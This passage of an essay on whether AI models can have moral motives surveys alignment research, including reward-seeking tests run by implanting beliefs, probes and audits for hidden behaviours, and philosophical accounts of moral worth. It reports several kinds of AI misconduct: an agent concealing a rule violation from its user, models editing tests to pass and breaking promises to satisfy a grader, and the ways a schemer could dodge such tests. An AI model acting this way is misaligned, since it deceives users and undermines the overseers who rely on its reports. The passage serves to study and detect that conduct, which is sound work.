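The finding suggests a drawback to training models on moral reasons. If a developer rewards reasoning that mentions fairness, the model will probably mention fairness more often, whether or not fairness affects what it does. Kutasov and colleagues' examples with ethical reasoning improved Claude's conduct, but they also taught it to write such reasoning, which makes that reasoning weaker evidence of its motive. Li and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem, because it worked even when the fine-tuning examples contained no written reasoning.

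### When stated reasons are good evidence

The same run also supports reading what models write. At the start, the model mentioned its hacking in nearly nine out of ten cases, although it gained no apparent benefit from doing so. Reasoning that no grader has scored may be candid because the model has had no pressure to hide anything in it.

A model can be more honest in its reasoning than in its answer. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a post on an online forum, describes an agent built from an official tutorial that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its reasoning, the agent recognised that a rule applied and that it could comply by refusing, but it then broke the rule and considered how to hide this. Its answer to the user concealed the violation. This is a single case, but a reader who saw only the answer would have had no reason to suspect a violation.

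Written reasoning is also more likely to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. A person who multiplies two large numbers on paper usually gets the answer from the working, while someone who already knows the answer can write down any working. Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which might explain why the largest model in a family often scored below a smaller one. If so, a capable model's trace reveals least on easy moral questions, such as whether to cheat a child, because the model hardly needs to write anything down to answer them.

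Stated reasons are most useful when they predict how an agent will act in situations it has not had a chance to rehearse. A shopkeeper who says he charges fair prices because his customers trust him has implied how he will treat a customer who trusts him with a blank cheque. Similarly, a model that gives a reason for refusing a request has implied which other requests it will refuse or accept, and testers can write such requests and check its responses.

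Suppose that a model whose stated reason really guides it will act as the reason implies in 90 per cent of new cases, while a model that only imitates the explanation will do so in 50 per cent. If the model acts as predicted in nine cases out of ten, the odds that its reason guides it increase by a factor of:

(0.9 ÷ 0.5)⁹ × (0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 40

An observer who began with even odds would now put the probability at about 0.98. The stated reason commits the tester to a prediction in advance better than the conduct alone could, which protects her from inventing an explanation to fit whatever the model does.

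*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a classification of what language models can do, defines a model's "moral motivation" as consistency between its stated principles and its outputs. This is practical to measure, and the trading model would rightly fail. But consistency doesn't show that a motive is moral. A merchant who says he is honest because honesty pays, and acts accordingly, is perfectly consistent. Another who says he is honest because cheating is wrong, but really wants to protect his reputation, will also look consistent until he can cheat a customer without anyone finding out.

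## Changing costs and beliefs to see what moves a system

Psychologists can stage a situation that would reveal a merchant's motive, but they can't do much to change what he wants or believes. Researchers who study artificial agents have more freedom. They can build a world in which an agent must sacrifice more and more to do right, or give two copies of the same agent opposite beliefs about what will earn a high score.

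### Raising the cost of helping

*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to test an agent's motive by raising costs. It starts with the example of a charity volunteer who may want either to help the community or to impress a date who works there. If the volunteer stops coming once the date moves elsewhere, the date was probably the reason. One who keeps coming, even when the shifts get longer, seems to care about the work.

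Animals can't explain their motives, so researchers have long studied those motives by making rewards harder to earn. In one common design, an animal has to repeat an action 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times to earn successive rewards, and the point at which it gives up indicates how much it wants the reward.

Mao and colleagues built a simple two-dimensional world in which a tall agent and a short agent gather fruit. The tall agent can pick from trees and shrubs and can digest any fruit, but it can't tell red fruit from yellow. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit and can reach only the shrubs, where it succeeds on 30 per cent of its attempts. It can't tell trees from shrubs, so it sometimes tries to pick fruit that is out of reach.

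The tall agent can feed itself. To help the short agent, it has to respond to a failed attempt by picking the yellow fruit and dropping it for the short agent to eat. The researchers counted a helping event only when this whole sequence occurred.

The researchers put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit. Nothing grows there, so the tall agent can't eat while it crosses to help. The researchers trained the agents with deserts of various sizes from 0 to 15, then tested them with sizes from 0 to 20, some of which were new to the agents. The agents' networks stayed fixed during the tests, but each agent's memory let it adapt to the desert it was in.

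The researchers trained three tall agents by reinforcement learning, using this reward function:

reward = own reward from fruit − β × max(own recent total − short agent's recent total, 0)

Each agent's recent total is the fruit it has eaten, with older fruit counting for less. The formula penalises the tall agent for getting ahead of its partner, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the tall agent's recent total is 10 and its partner's is 6, the tall agent loses 3 points at that step when β is 0.75, 2 when it is 0.5, and 1 when it is 0.25.

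As the desert grew, the agent with a β of 0.75 consistently helped more than the agent with a β of 0.5. The agent with a β of 0.25 gave no help once the cost increased.

### Why persistence is not enough

Mao and colleagues wrote that they could not yet draw any conclusion about these agents' moral cognition. They had tested only the first of their two conditions for saying that one agent behaves more morally than another, which is that the more moral agent must be less sensitive to cost when its behaviour is morally relevant. They had not tested the second, that this agent must still respond sensibly to cost when nothing moral is at stake.

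The second condition is meant to rule out agents that are merely stubborn. A shopkeeper who closes for a day to return an overpayment seems honest, unless he would do the same to look for a lost button. Similarly, the most helpful agent may have crossed large deserts because it was slow to change its routine. To find out, the researchers would have had to raise the cost of a morally neutral behaviour as well. They doubted their agents would behave any differently if the short agent weren't there.

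Even a tall agent that met both conditions might not care about its partner. The formula penalises it for being ahead, and it could avoid the penalty either by helping or by eating less. An agent that helps for this reason resembles a student who takes Elaine's electric shocks only to end his own distress. The experiment is more convincing as a check on the method, because the researchers knew which agent had the strongest built-in concern about inequality and the test ranked all three correctly. However, it used only one agent for each value of β.

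Raising the cost measures how strong a motive is, but a strong motive need not be moral. A merchant obsessed with his reputation might give up more money to protect it than an honest merchant would to stay honest. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something that matters to only one of them, such as whether anyone will hear about the sale. The volunteer's date moving away is such a change, but a wider desert is not.

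It is also unclear what counts as a cost for a language model. In the task in *Outraged AI* (2025), one player divides 30 points with another, and an onlooker can cut the divider's earnings to zero by giving up between 0 and 9 of its own 10 points. According to the paper's title, language models "prioritise emotion over cost" when they enforce fairness. But nobody has shown that language models want points, so a model that gives up nine of them may only be writing what an indignant person would do.

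Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to high scores from graders, which is a better reason to think that some language models want such scores.

### Why training can favour several motives at once

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025 to work out which motives training would favour. In this model, an AI system is a collection of patterns of computation that push it towards particular actions. When an action scores well, training strengthens the patterns that pushed the system towards it. A motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions the system expects to bring about a certain result.

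Suppose developers train a coding agent and score it by how many tests its programs pass. A pattern gains lasting influence through a chain of causes:

the program passes the tests → the grader gives it a high score → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern guides the agent after release

The target of a motive can be any point along this chain or something beyond it. For a bundle of habits, the target is the beginning of the chain. For a reward-seeker, it is the high score, and for a schemer (a model that cooperates in training to gain power later), it is something beyond the end. Passing the tests serves all three motives, so training strengthens them all.

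High scores, like the thousand routine sales, do not change the odds between these motives, so the outcome depends on which motives the system is likely to develop.

A single general motive may be simpler to represent than hundreds of habits, and it still works on tasks for which the system has no habit. But habits are faster because they skip the reasoning about why a high score would be useful. Many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which might make schemers more likely. Critics reply that counting possible goals is uninformative unless we know which ones a neural network learns easily. Pretraining and the developer's documents may also make the intended motive likely from the start.

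Flaws in the scoring put the intended motive at a disadvantage. If one of the tests for a coding task is wrong, an agent motivated to write correct programs will score lower than one that writes whatever passes. Training won't necessarily produce the second agent, because it can only strengthen behaviour that the system tries. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have raised their scores.

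### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A reward-seeker should behave differently when its beliefs about what the grader rewards change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research based a test on this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). By their definition, a model that scores well without ever representing its grader is not a reward-seeker.

The simplest way to change a model's beliefs would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. But a capable model may not believe the statement, or may suspect a test and do what it thinks the real evaluator wants. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues published, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that.

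They therefore trained the beliefs into the model with synthetic documents, as Li and colleagues did in the cheese experiment. But the new documents described only what graders and other parties preferred, without showing an assistant whose response to those preferences the model could imitate.

The preferences concerned trivial points of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Neither choice is better, so a model has little reason of its own to prefer one. The documents included style guides, training manuals and transcripts of company meetings.

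The researchers first taught each model about one party's preference at a time, but this failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, adopted a style after learning that European law required it, because it reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law. Similarly, a model whose only aim was to serve its users might adopt the grader's style because it assumed that users liked that style too.

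The solution was to make the parties disagree. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards double quotation marks while users prefer single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. The researchers used about 4,600 documents for each party's preference and kept the two sides similar in length, tone and variety. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated:

grader gap = (rate of double quotation marks when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't)

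If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed users' preferences instead, and zero for one that always used double quotation marks out of habit.

Højmark and colleagues often report the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the rate. Log-odds account for how little room a rate near 0 or 100 per cent has to move. Rises from 50 to 73 per cent and from 95 to 98 per cent each add about 1 to the log-odds.

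### Trying the test on models with known aims

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model is trying to achieve, so the researchers first tried the test on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to act on behalf of the chosen party in tasks where the parties disagreed. They kept the attempts in which it did so, removed the instruction, and had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own goal. They then fine-tuned the model on the results.

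On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party for all three versions. For the version trained to please graders, the gap between grader and users was 81 percentage points in one comparison. The test was also mostly correct on three other sets of tasks, but there it showed the user-pleasing version slightly favouring the grader.

Højmark and colleagues blame that version rather than the test. They say the original model already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had less effect than the other two kinds. This is plausible, because the training moved the gap towards users. But a researcher who didn't know how the model had been trained would have drawn the wrong conclusion from those three sets of tasks.

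Redwood Research provided two models for a more independent check. It had trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. The table shows the average gap in the grader's favour for a choice between two ways of building a list.

| Model | Before learning to cheat | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
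| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The difference between the models matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly. This is good evidence for the test, because a habit of editing tests wouldn't lead a model to change how it builds lists. The documents also never mentioned the cheats these models had learned. At least in gpt-oss-120b, the training seems to have produced a more general tendency to satisfy the grader.

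### Honesty during the training of o3

Højmark and colleagues next tested four snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each snapshot to cover every pair among four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law), in both directions and for three points of style.

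The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 sets of coding tasks grew from the early to the late snapshots against every other party. Gaps between two other parties changed comparatively little, so the later snapshots are unlikely to have simply become more obedient to whatever the documents described. The rise was clear on short tasks, but smaller or uncertain on two of the four main sets.

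The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

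| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early snapshot's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late snapshot's odds by about 68. In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership would consider a broken commitment a failure even if the task succeeded. It then reasoned that keeping the promise would make it fail the grader's tests, and broke the promise, which it described as "explicit deception". In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, beliefs about the grader also affected the late snapshot much more than the early one.

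The late snapshot already broke promises at about the same rate without the documents, so the figure of 87 per cent does not mean that they taught it to do so. The bigger change was in the other copy, which almost stopped breaking promises once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who tested only that copy might have thought it fairly honest, even though its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted.

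Both copies of the early snapshot broke fewer promises than the original snapshot did. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on documents that repeatedly mention honesty makes a model more honest, regardless of who the documents say prefers it. Comparing the two copies with each other helps account for this effect, because both were trained on many documents about honesty.

These results come from one training run, and the snapshots lacked the safety training that models normally get before release. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate them with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, which would mean that reinforcement learning doesn't always do so. But Højmark and colleagues got reliable results only after extensively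 revising their documents and training method, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the method needs adjusting.

### What changing beliefs cannot settle

A model might want a high score for its own sake or because low-scoring models get retrained. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both motives, and their test doesn't distinguish them, because a schemer that thinks its survival depends on the grader will follow the grader's preferences just as a pure reward-seeker does.

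Mallen and Shlegeris discuss another experiment that could separate these two. Developers would credibly offer the model a high score for doing something harmful. Accepting would reveal a motive that the developers would then try to train away. The table compares how models with different aims would be expected to act in the two experiments.

| What the model wants | If the grader and the developer disagree | If offered a high score for a harmful act |
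|---|---|---|
| High scores | Follows the grader | Accepts |
| Power after its release | Follows the grader, if scores decide what gets released | Refuses, to avoid discovery |
| What its developers intend | Follows the developer | Refuses |
| Nothing general (it has a bundle of habits) | Carries on as before | Depends on its habits |

The offer would expose a pure reward-seeker, but a careful schemer would refuse it, as a well-meaning model would. Using both experiments would help distinguish the two, unless the schemer realised that following the grader in the first experiment could also expose it.

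The belief test compares only the parties researchers choose to include. A model might follow the grader over users but be moved more strongly by something else, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Batson's method of elimination had the same weakness.

The most serious problem is that a reward-seeker may recognise the test and do whatever the tester would approve of, and so look like a model that cares about its users. Training the beliefs into a model makes the test harder to notice than stating them in a prompt, and the researchers found no clear sign in their transcripts that models doubted the implanted beliefs. They are unsure whether this will hold for more capable models, which might realise that someone has altered their beliefs.

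Even an unsuspecting model may not recall the belief when it matters. Models that could state the grader's preference when asked sometimes failed to recall it during a task, and the researchers suspect this happens more in complicated settings. Most of the tasks were short programming problems, far simpler than the long research projects where a hidden motive could do the most harm.

### Looking for motives inside the model

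A model can act to please a grader without mentioning the grader. In tests designed to tempt them, two of the o3 snapshots discussed graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. At least 7 per cent of transcripts therefore contained such actions without any discussion of graders to alert a reader. For this reason, researchers also look for signs of motive in a model's internal activity.

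Højmark and colleagues describe two such findings by Anthropic. The company found signs of awareness of a grader in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompts nor the model mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished training environments that were easy to exploit from those that were harder to exploit, and this distinction grew during training.

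Even an honest student knows that a teacher will mark her exam, so being aware of a grader is not a motive. Anthropic's researchers examined motive more directly by suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and it scored lower in training, so the representation had been influencing what it did. But the changes were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the style and presentation habits that graders encourage.

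Researchers often do this work with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect something in a model's internal activity. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) used probes on models that had received a hint about the answer to a question but didn't mention it in their reasoning. In models from the Qwen and Gemma families, a probe could identify the hinted answer more than 86 per cent of the time. The trace of the hint was stronger near the end of the reasoning than in the middle. This suggests that the model had returned to the hint, but a trace can also be present when the hint has no effect on the answer.

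Probes have a mixed record of finding hidden goals. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found probes ineffective on a model with a hidden goal, but its own probes worked very well in that setting. It also notes that comparisons between probes and methods that only read a model's outputs have given mixed results.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that examine a model's internals can identify the considerations that drive its decisions, which is close to asking about a motive. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each case had ten pieces of information, and the rule used between one and four of them. Some copies learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to explain it falsely, and some learned no explanation. In one example of a false explanation, the model decides whether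 to break a safety policy based on the risk and how closely anyone is watching, but gives the user's authorisation and trustworthiness as its reasons.

An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of a tool that analyses the model's internals, and had to predict further decisions. When the model explained itself correctly, asking it worked at least as well as any of these tools. When the explanation was missing or false, the best tools, which estimate how strongly each piece of information affects the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other well-known methods gave no reliable benefit, largely because their results reflected the information the model had received more than the information it was using to decide.

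Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

Here I is the amount of information the tool adds about the model's decision, beyond what the model's past decisions and explanation already reveal. If I is 0.02, measured with natural logarithms, the gain can be at most 0.10, or 10 percentage points. If the investigator already has enough evidence to work out the rule, I is zero and looking inside the model adds nothing.

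In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and trained the models not to disclose them. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool used another model to write many varied texts for the target model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the target model.

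Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With the stronger kind, the tools did slightly worse than conversation alone. Success fell to 22.3 per cent with one tool that altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up.

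Sheshadri and colleagues could check every guess because they had planted the behaviours themselves. Hein and colleagues' brain study had the same advantage. An investigator studying a newly trained model has no known answers to check against, and motives that develop gradually in ordinary training may be harder to find than behaviours planted by a short round of fine-tuning. Finding a hidden behaviour also doesn't reveal the motive for it. A model that flatters one group of researchers may want their approval, or it may only have learned to continue a pattern from its training examples.

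## Whether a learned motive can be a moral one

Suppose these tools improve enough to show that an honest model refuses to overcharge a customer because it represents her trust and the unfairness of abusing it, and not because of any belief about graders. Philosophers would still disagree about whether this is a moral motive, because they disagree about what a moral motive is.

### A will that gives itself the law

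For Kant, a person who acts from duty obeys a law that her own reason gives her. He calls this autonomy. Its opposite is heteronomy, in which something outside the will, such as a desire or someone else's command, supplies the rule. *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Manna and Nath, 2021) argues that no machine could be autonomous in this sense.

They first argue that an AI system's best actions only conform to duty, like the merchant's fair prices, because the system carries out instructions that its programmers chose in order to please its users. They then turn to the categorical imperative, Kant's term for a command that holds whatever a person wants. In their view, a programmer could write this command into a machine only as an instruction for reaching some goal. That would make it a hypothetical imperative, which tells someone what to do if she wants a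 certain result. Finally, they argue that a person tempted to cheat can set the temptation aside, while a machine cannot go beyond its initial programming.

These arguments apply better to a program whose rules somebody wrote than to a language model. No programmer told o3 to break its promises when it believed the grader cared only about finishing the task. A Kantian can reply that training is as external to a model as programming is. But upbringing is external to a child too, so the Kantian has to explain why training rules out autonomy and upbringing does not.

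Kant thought that natural causes determine human actions too, as far as anyone can observe them, so the fact that a machine's behaviour has causes cannot explain why its learned motives would not be moral. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) describes the view of contemporary Kantians that physical forces produce a free action just as they produce a reflex, and that the action is free because the agent has reasons for it. On that view, the question about machines is whether they can have reasons.

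Manna and Nath acknowledge that Kant never explicitly excluded non-human moral agents, since he thought any sufficiently rational being could be one. They are confident that present machines lack the necessary kind of reason. They may be right, but this is hard to test. Kant doubted that even the most searching self-examination could assure a person that she had acted from duty, and if so, no experiment can show that a machine's will gave itself the moral law. A Kantian who rejects the honest model must therefore do so because of the kind of thing it is, regardless of how it behaves.

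### Following Kant's rule without being a moral agent

Sanwoolu (2025) agrees that AI systems lack the freedom and autonomy that Kant requires, but argues in *Kantian deontology for AI* that they can follow his principles. A child who copies her parents' honesty does something good before she understands why. In the same way, developers can constrain a system morally without holding it morally accountable.

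Sanwoolu proposes Kant's formula of universal law as the constraint. Under this formula, one should act only on a maxim that one could also will to be a law for everyone. The system would generate a maxim for a possible action and then check whether everyone could act on it. Sanwoolu tried this with Google's Gemini, using the case of Harry, who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini's first answer gave Harry's maxim as using such an oven even though it wastes energy, and classed this as unethical because resources would run out if everyone did the same. When Sanwoolu prompted it for other possible maxims, its answer included the possibility that Harry could not afford a better oven, and described this case as "trickier".

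The second answer takes more account of Harry's circumstances. But Kant's test applies to the maxim on which a person really acts, and Harry has one whatever Gemini suggests. A model testing its own conduct could describe it in several ways and pick a description that passes. Some of Li and colleagues' models did something similar when they reinterpreted their safety rules to justify a harmful act. The test works only if the model states the maxim it actually acts on, so Sanwoolu's proposal still depends on knowing the model's motive.

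Sanwoolu also considers a grocer who has kept his prices fair for so long that he does it automatically. She still counts this as moral action, because a human being can deliberate and choose. A person and a machine that ran their shops with identical habits would therefore deserve different verdicts. That is reasonable if only the person could notice that his habit had become unfair and change it. If the machine could do this too, the different verdicts would have to rest entirely on free will.

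### Becoming just by doing just acts

Aristotle gave habit a much larger role than Kant did. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (fourth century BC), he says that people become just by doing just acts. In Book II, chapter 4, he answers the objection that someone who does just acts would seem to be just already, as someone who writes grammatically would seem to know grammar.

Aristotle replies that a person can write a grammatical sentence by luck or because somebody told her what to write. She knows grammar only if the sentence comes from her own knowledge. The virtues require more. A person acts justly only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from "a firm and unchangeable character". A just act is one that a just person would do, but a learner can do it before she is just. By repeating such acts, she gradually acquires a just character.

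This picture is attractive to engineers because it starts with behaviour and ends with motive. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) propose building moral machines this way. Their machine would learn from people's reactions, from reflecting on its own past actions, and from observing people of excellent character. They suggest using inverse reinforcement learning to infer what such people value. They also propose collecting new examples from volunteers, because records of historical saints and heroes are too few and too remote from modern life.

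Berberich and Diepold expect the volunteers to behave better than usual because they know someone is recording them. This would improve the conduct in the data but make it poor evidence of virtue, since a volunteer who is generous for the camera does not choose generosity for its own sake. A learner that inferred her values correctly might learn to care about being seen as generous.

They leave open whether their machine would be moral or only simulate morality. For practical purposes, they would call it moral if people could not distinguish its behaviour from a human's. Aristotle's chapter shows why matching behaviour is not enough for virtue, because the learner does the same acts as the just person without yet being just.

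Existing language models meet some of Aristotle's conditions more fully than others. Knowledge seems the easiest, because even the very small model in Zhu and Lazar's study could list most of the considerations that matter in a dilemma. The late version of o3 did not choose honesty for its own sake, because its honesty depended heavily on its prediction of what the grader wanted. The trading model did not have a firm character, because a few contrary examples overturned its preference for the Charter. Aristotle might have expected this of a model that had read about the Charter but never practised following it in hard cases. He compares people who discuss virtue without practising it to patients who listen carefully to their doctor but ignore the advice.

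These failures do not show that better training must fail. Berberich and Diepold argue that another kind of being with the same capacity for reason and character could be virtuous on Aristotle's account. They add that by happiness Aristotle means living well rather than a pleasant feeling, so a machine without feelings could still pursue it. But they overlook that Aristotle, just before the chapter on just acts, treats pleasure as a sign of character. Someone who gives up an indulgence is temperate if they do it gladly, but not if they resent it. A machine that felt nothing could not show this sign, and it is unclear what would replace pleasure and pain in its moral education.

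### Being moved by what makes the act right

Some philosophers think that a moral motive requires neither a self-legislating will nor a fully formed character. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), uses the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is theft from Jim's owner, and he expects to feel guilty. But he has come to see Jim as a person like himself and cannot bring himself to turn him in. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves moral credit because he acts for the reasons that make the act right, even though he believes it is wrong.

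Julia Markovits defends a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010). She argues that an action has moral worth when the reasons that move the agent are the reasons that justify the action. A shopkeeper meets this standard when he charges a fair price because his customer trusts him and would suffer from being cheated, even if he never thinks about duty.

Barbara Herman's case of the stolen art is an objection to views like Arpaly's, since her sympathetic helper would just as readily help a thief carry art out of a museum. A defender of Arpaly can reply that the case bears only on what the helper does at the museum. When he helps a neighbour carry her own furniture, her need both moves him and makes it right to help. Paulina Sliwa has argued that this still leaves too much to luck, and that an act has moral worth only if the agent knows that it is right. The dispute is about whether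 moral credit depends only on the reason the agent acts on in this case or also on how reliably that reason leads to the right act.

Michael Smith raises a different worry, about people who think of duty too much. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he distinguishes two ways of wanting to do what is right. A person may want particular things that are in fact right, such as her friends' welfare and honest dealing. Or she may want to do whatever is right, under that description, and care about her friends only because morality requires it. Smith thinks good people care about their friends directly, and he calls the second attitude a fetish. He was arguing against philosophers who think a moral judgement can motivate a person only with the help of a separate desire to do right.

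Smith's contrast bears on which motives developers should try to teach. Suppose one shopkeeper cares about his customers and another cares only about doing whatever is right. Both hear a clever but mistaken argument for cheating customers who are strangers. If the second shopkeeper accepts it, he has no reason left to resist, while the first still does not want the strangers to lose their money. But the first may never ask whether he treats his suppliers fairly, because his concern is for his customers. Hallvard Lillehammer (1997) replied to Smith that a general concern to do right can be admirable when a person's affections fail. Kant's grieving philanthropist is an example.

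Right-reasons accounts are the most favourable to the honest model, which responds to the customer's trust. But a smoke alarm also responds to what makes an alarm appropriate, and nobody thinks it cares about fires. Arpaly's own view requires more than this kind of response, because she takes moral concern to affect what people notice and feel as well as how they act. Someone who cares about fairness, for example, will spot an unfair arrangement before anyone points it out. Researchers could test a model for that kind of attention much more easily than for feeling.

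### Whether a machine can have reasons at all

In their 2015 paper on weapons that choose their own targets, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser deny that a machine could act for the right reasons. They argue first that no list of rules can capture human moral judgement, so a robot cannot reproduce it. This argument has less force against systems that learn from examples, but Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also say that moral judgement needs abilities that robots cannot have, such as moral imagination.

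In their second argument, they grant that a robot might make decisions as good as a person's, or better. They think these decisions would still be defective, because the robot would not make them for the right reasons. They compare the robot to a sociopathic soldier. He takes no pleasure in killing and obeys the laws of war, but he never sees the harm he causes as a reason not to cause it. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to fight, even if he never killed anyone unlawfully.

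The argument assumes that a machine has no beliefs or desires and cannot treat a fact as a reason. Whether this is true depends partly on what such states are. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on a system's mechanisms to test whether they store goals and keep them stable, or whether the system merely appears to have goals. Kobayashi and colleagues intervened in this way when they altered a model's internal state and changed where the agent went. If this is all that having a goal involves, some machines already have goals. Purves and colleagues could answer that steering towards a red square still falls far short of treating a person's death as a reason.

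John Danaher and Jilles Smids disagree about whether behaviour could settle such questions. Danaher's *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020) is about moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count for their own sake. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves like beings that have moral status, we should grant it the same status. Behaviour is our only evidence about other people's minds, he reasons, so demanding more from robots would be arbitrary. He does not claim that there is nothing behind the behaviour, and he counts observable brain activity as behaviour.

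Smids replied in the same year that people infer minds from behaviour because minds are the best explanation of it. With a robot, we also know how engineers designed it and what they intended, and this knowledge can make another explanation better. His reply applies to motives as well as to moral status, and Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose a stranger comforts a crying child, which people do with probability 0.9 if they care and 0.2 if they don't. An observer who began with even odds would now think it 82 per cent likely that the stranger cares. If engineers trained a system to say comforting things, it might say them with probability 0.9 if it cares and 0.85 if it doesn't. The same observer would then think it only 51 per cent likely that the system cares.

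Smids has the stronger argument in this exchange about motives. But his argument allows for evidence that imitation would not predict, such as a model that keeps acting on a concern after its training has begun to reward something else.

### Purposes of its own

A system might have goals without having purposes of its own. Shea (2026) summarises a new argument for this position in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*. He accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but argues that people currently impose them from outside, while living things have their own. He says that purposes in nature arise together with goal-directed behaviour in a way that has no counterpart in current AI.

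Shea applies this even to systems that pursue goals nobody wanted them to have. So if a model schemed against its developers, that would not show that its purposes are its own. He does not think only living tissue could have purposes of its own, and he sees "tiny hints" that AI systems might develop in that direction.

In *Representation and Agency*, Shea contrasts theories that attribute agency based on patterns of behaviour with theories that require real internal representations. He argues that the second kind should also require some unity of purpose. A language model that can play an honest shopkeeper in one conversation and a swindler in the next may have trouble meeting this requirement.

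If Shea is right, the honest model serves its developers' purpose when it deals fairly, regardless of how it represents the customer. But this may not stop its motive from being moral. A conscript ordered to rescue civilians serves a purpose that the army imposed on him, and he may still be moved by their danger. However, the conscript was able to care about people before he received his orders. Someone who thinks a model's concern could be moral has to show that training can create this capacity as well as direct it.

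### Whether an imitated motive is borrowed

A common objection is that if a model learned to express concern from people who felt it, the concern seems to be theirs rather than the model's.

But children also learn by imitation. In an interview in the University of Kansas's *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it* (2025), Sanwoolu points out that adults usually teach honesty by example rather than by announcing a moral code. Most honest adults began by copying someone, so a motive learned from someone else can become one's own. Kant's remark that there is no imitation in morality is consistent with this, because it is about how we know which examples are good.

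Whether a learned motive is a moral one depends on how it works now. A girl who has only borrowed her father's honesty will drop it when he leaves the room, or apply it only to the kinds of lies he has mentioned. If the honesty has become her own, she will extend it to cases he never discussed, and she may tell him that he was wrong to lie to the neighbours. If she lies, she still has her reason to be honest, whereas the ideal clone of the mixed shopkeepers becomes more likely to cheat after one dishonest sale.

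The comparison with children has limits, because children seem to bring motives of their own to imitation. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2006 that 18-month-olds would readily hand a stranger something he had dropped and could not reach. In 2008 they found that 20-month-olds who had received a toy for helping later helped less than those who had received nothing. A child who copies her parents' kindness may therefore be learning how to express a concern she already has. A base model has learned from far more examples of kindness than any child, but nobody has shown that it starts with a similar concern.

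The objection therefore fails as a general claim about imitation. It is strongest when it concerns what was in the learner beforehand and whether the learned motive can persist without its source.

### Why observed values need an anchor

A learned motive may be fully the learner's own and still be a bad one. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) distinguishes two ways to give a machine values. Mimetic alignment copies what people do, say or prefer. Anchored alignment ties the machine's behaviour to values that are worth having for their own sake, such as honesty, fairness and health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would be honest except in familiar cases, such as lying to a would-be murderer.

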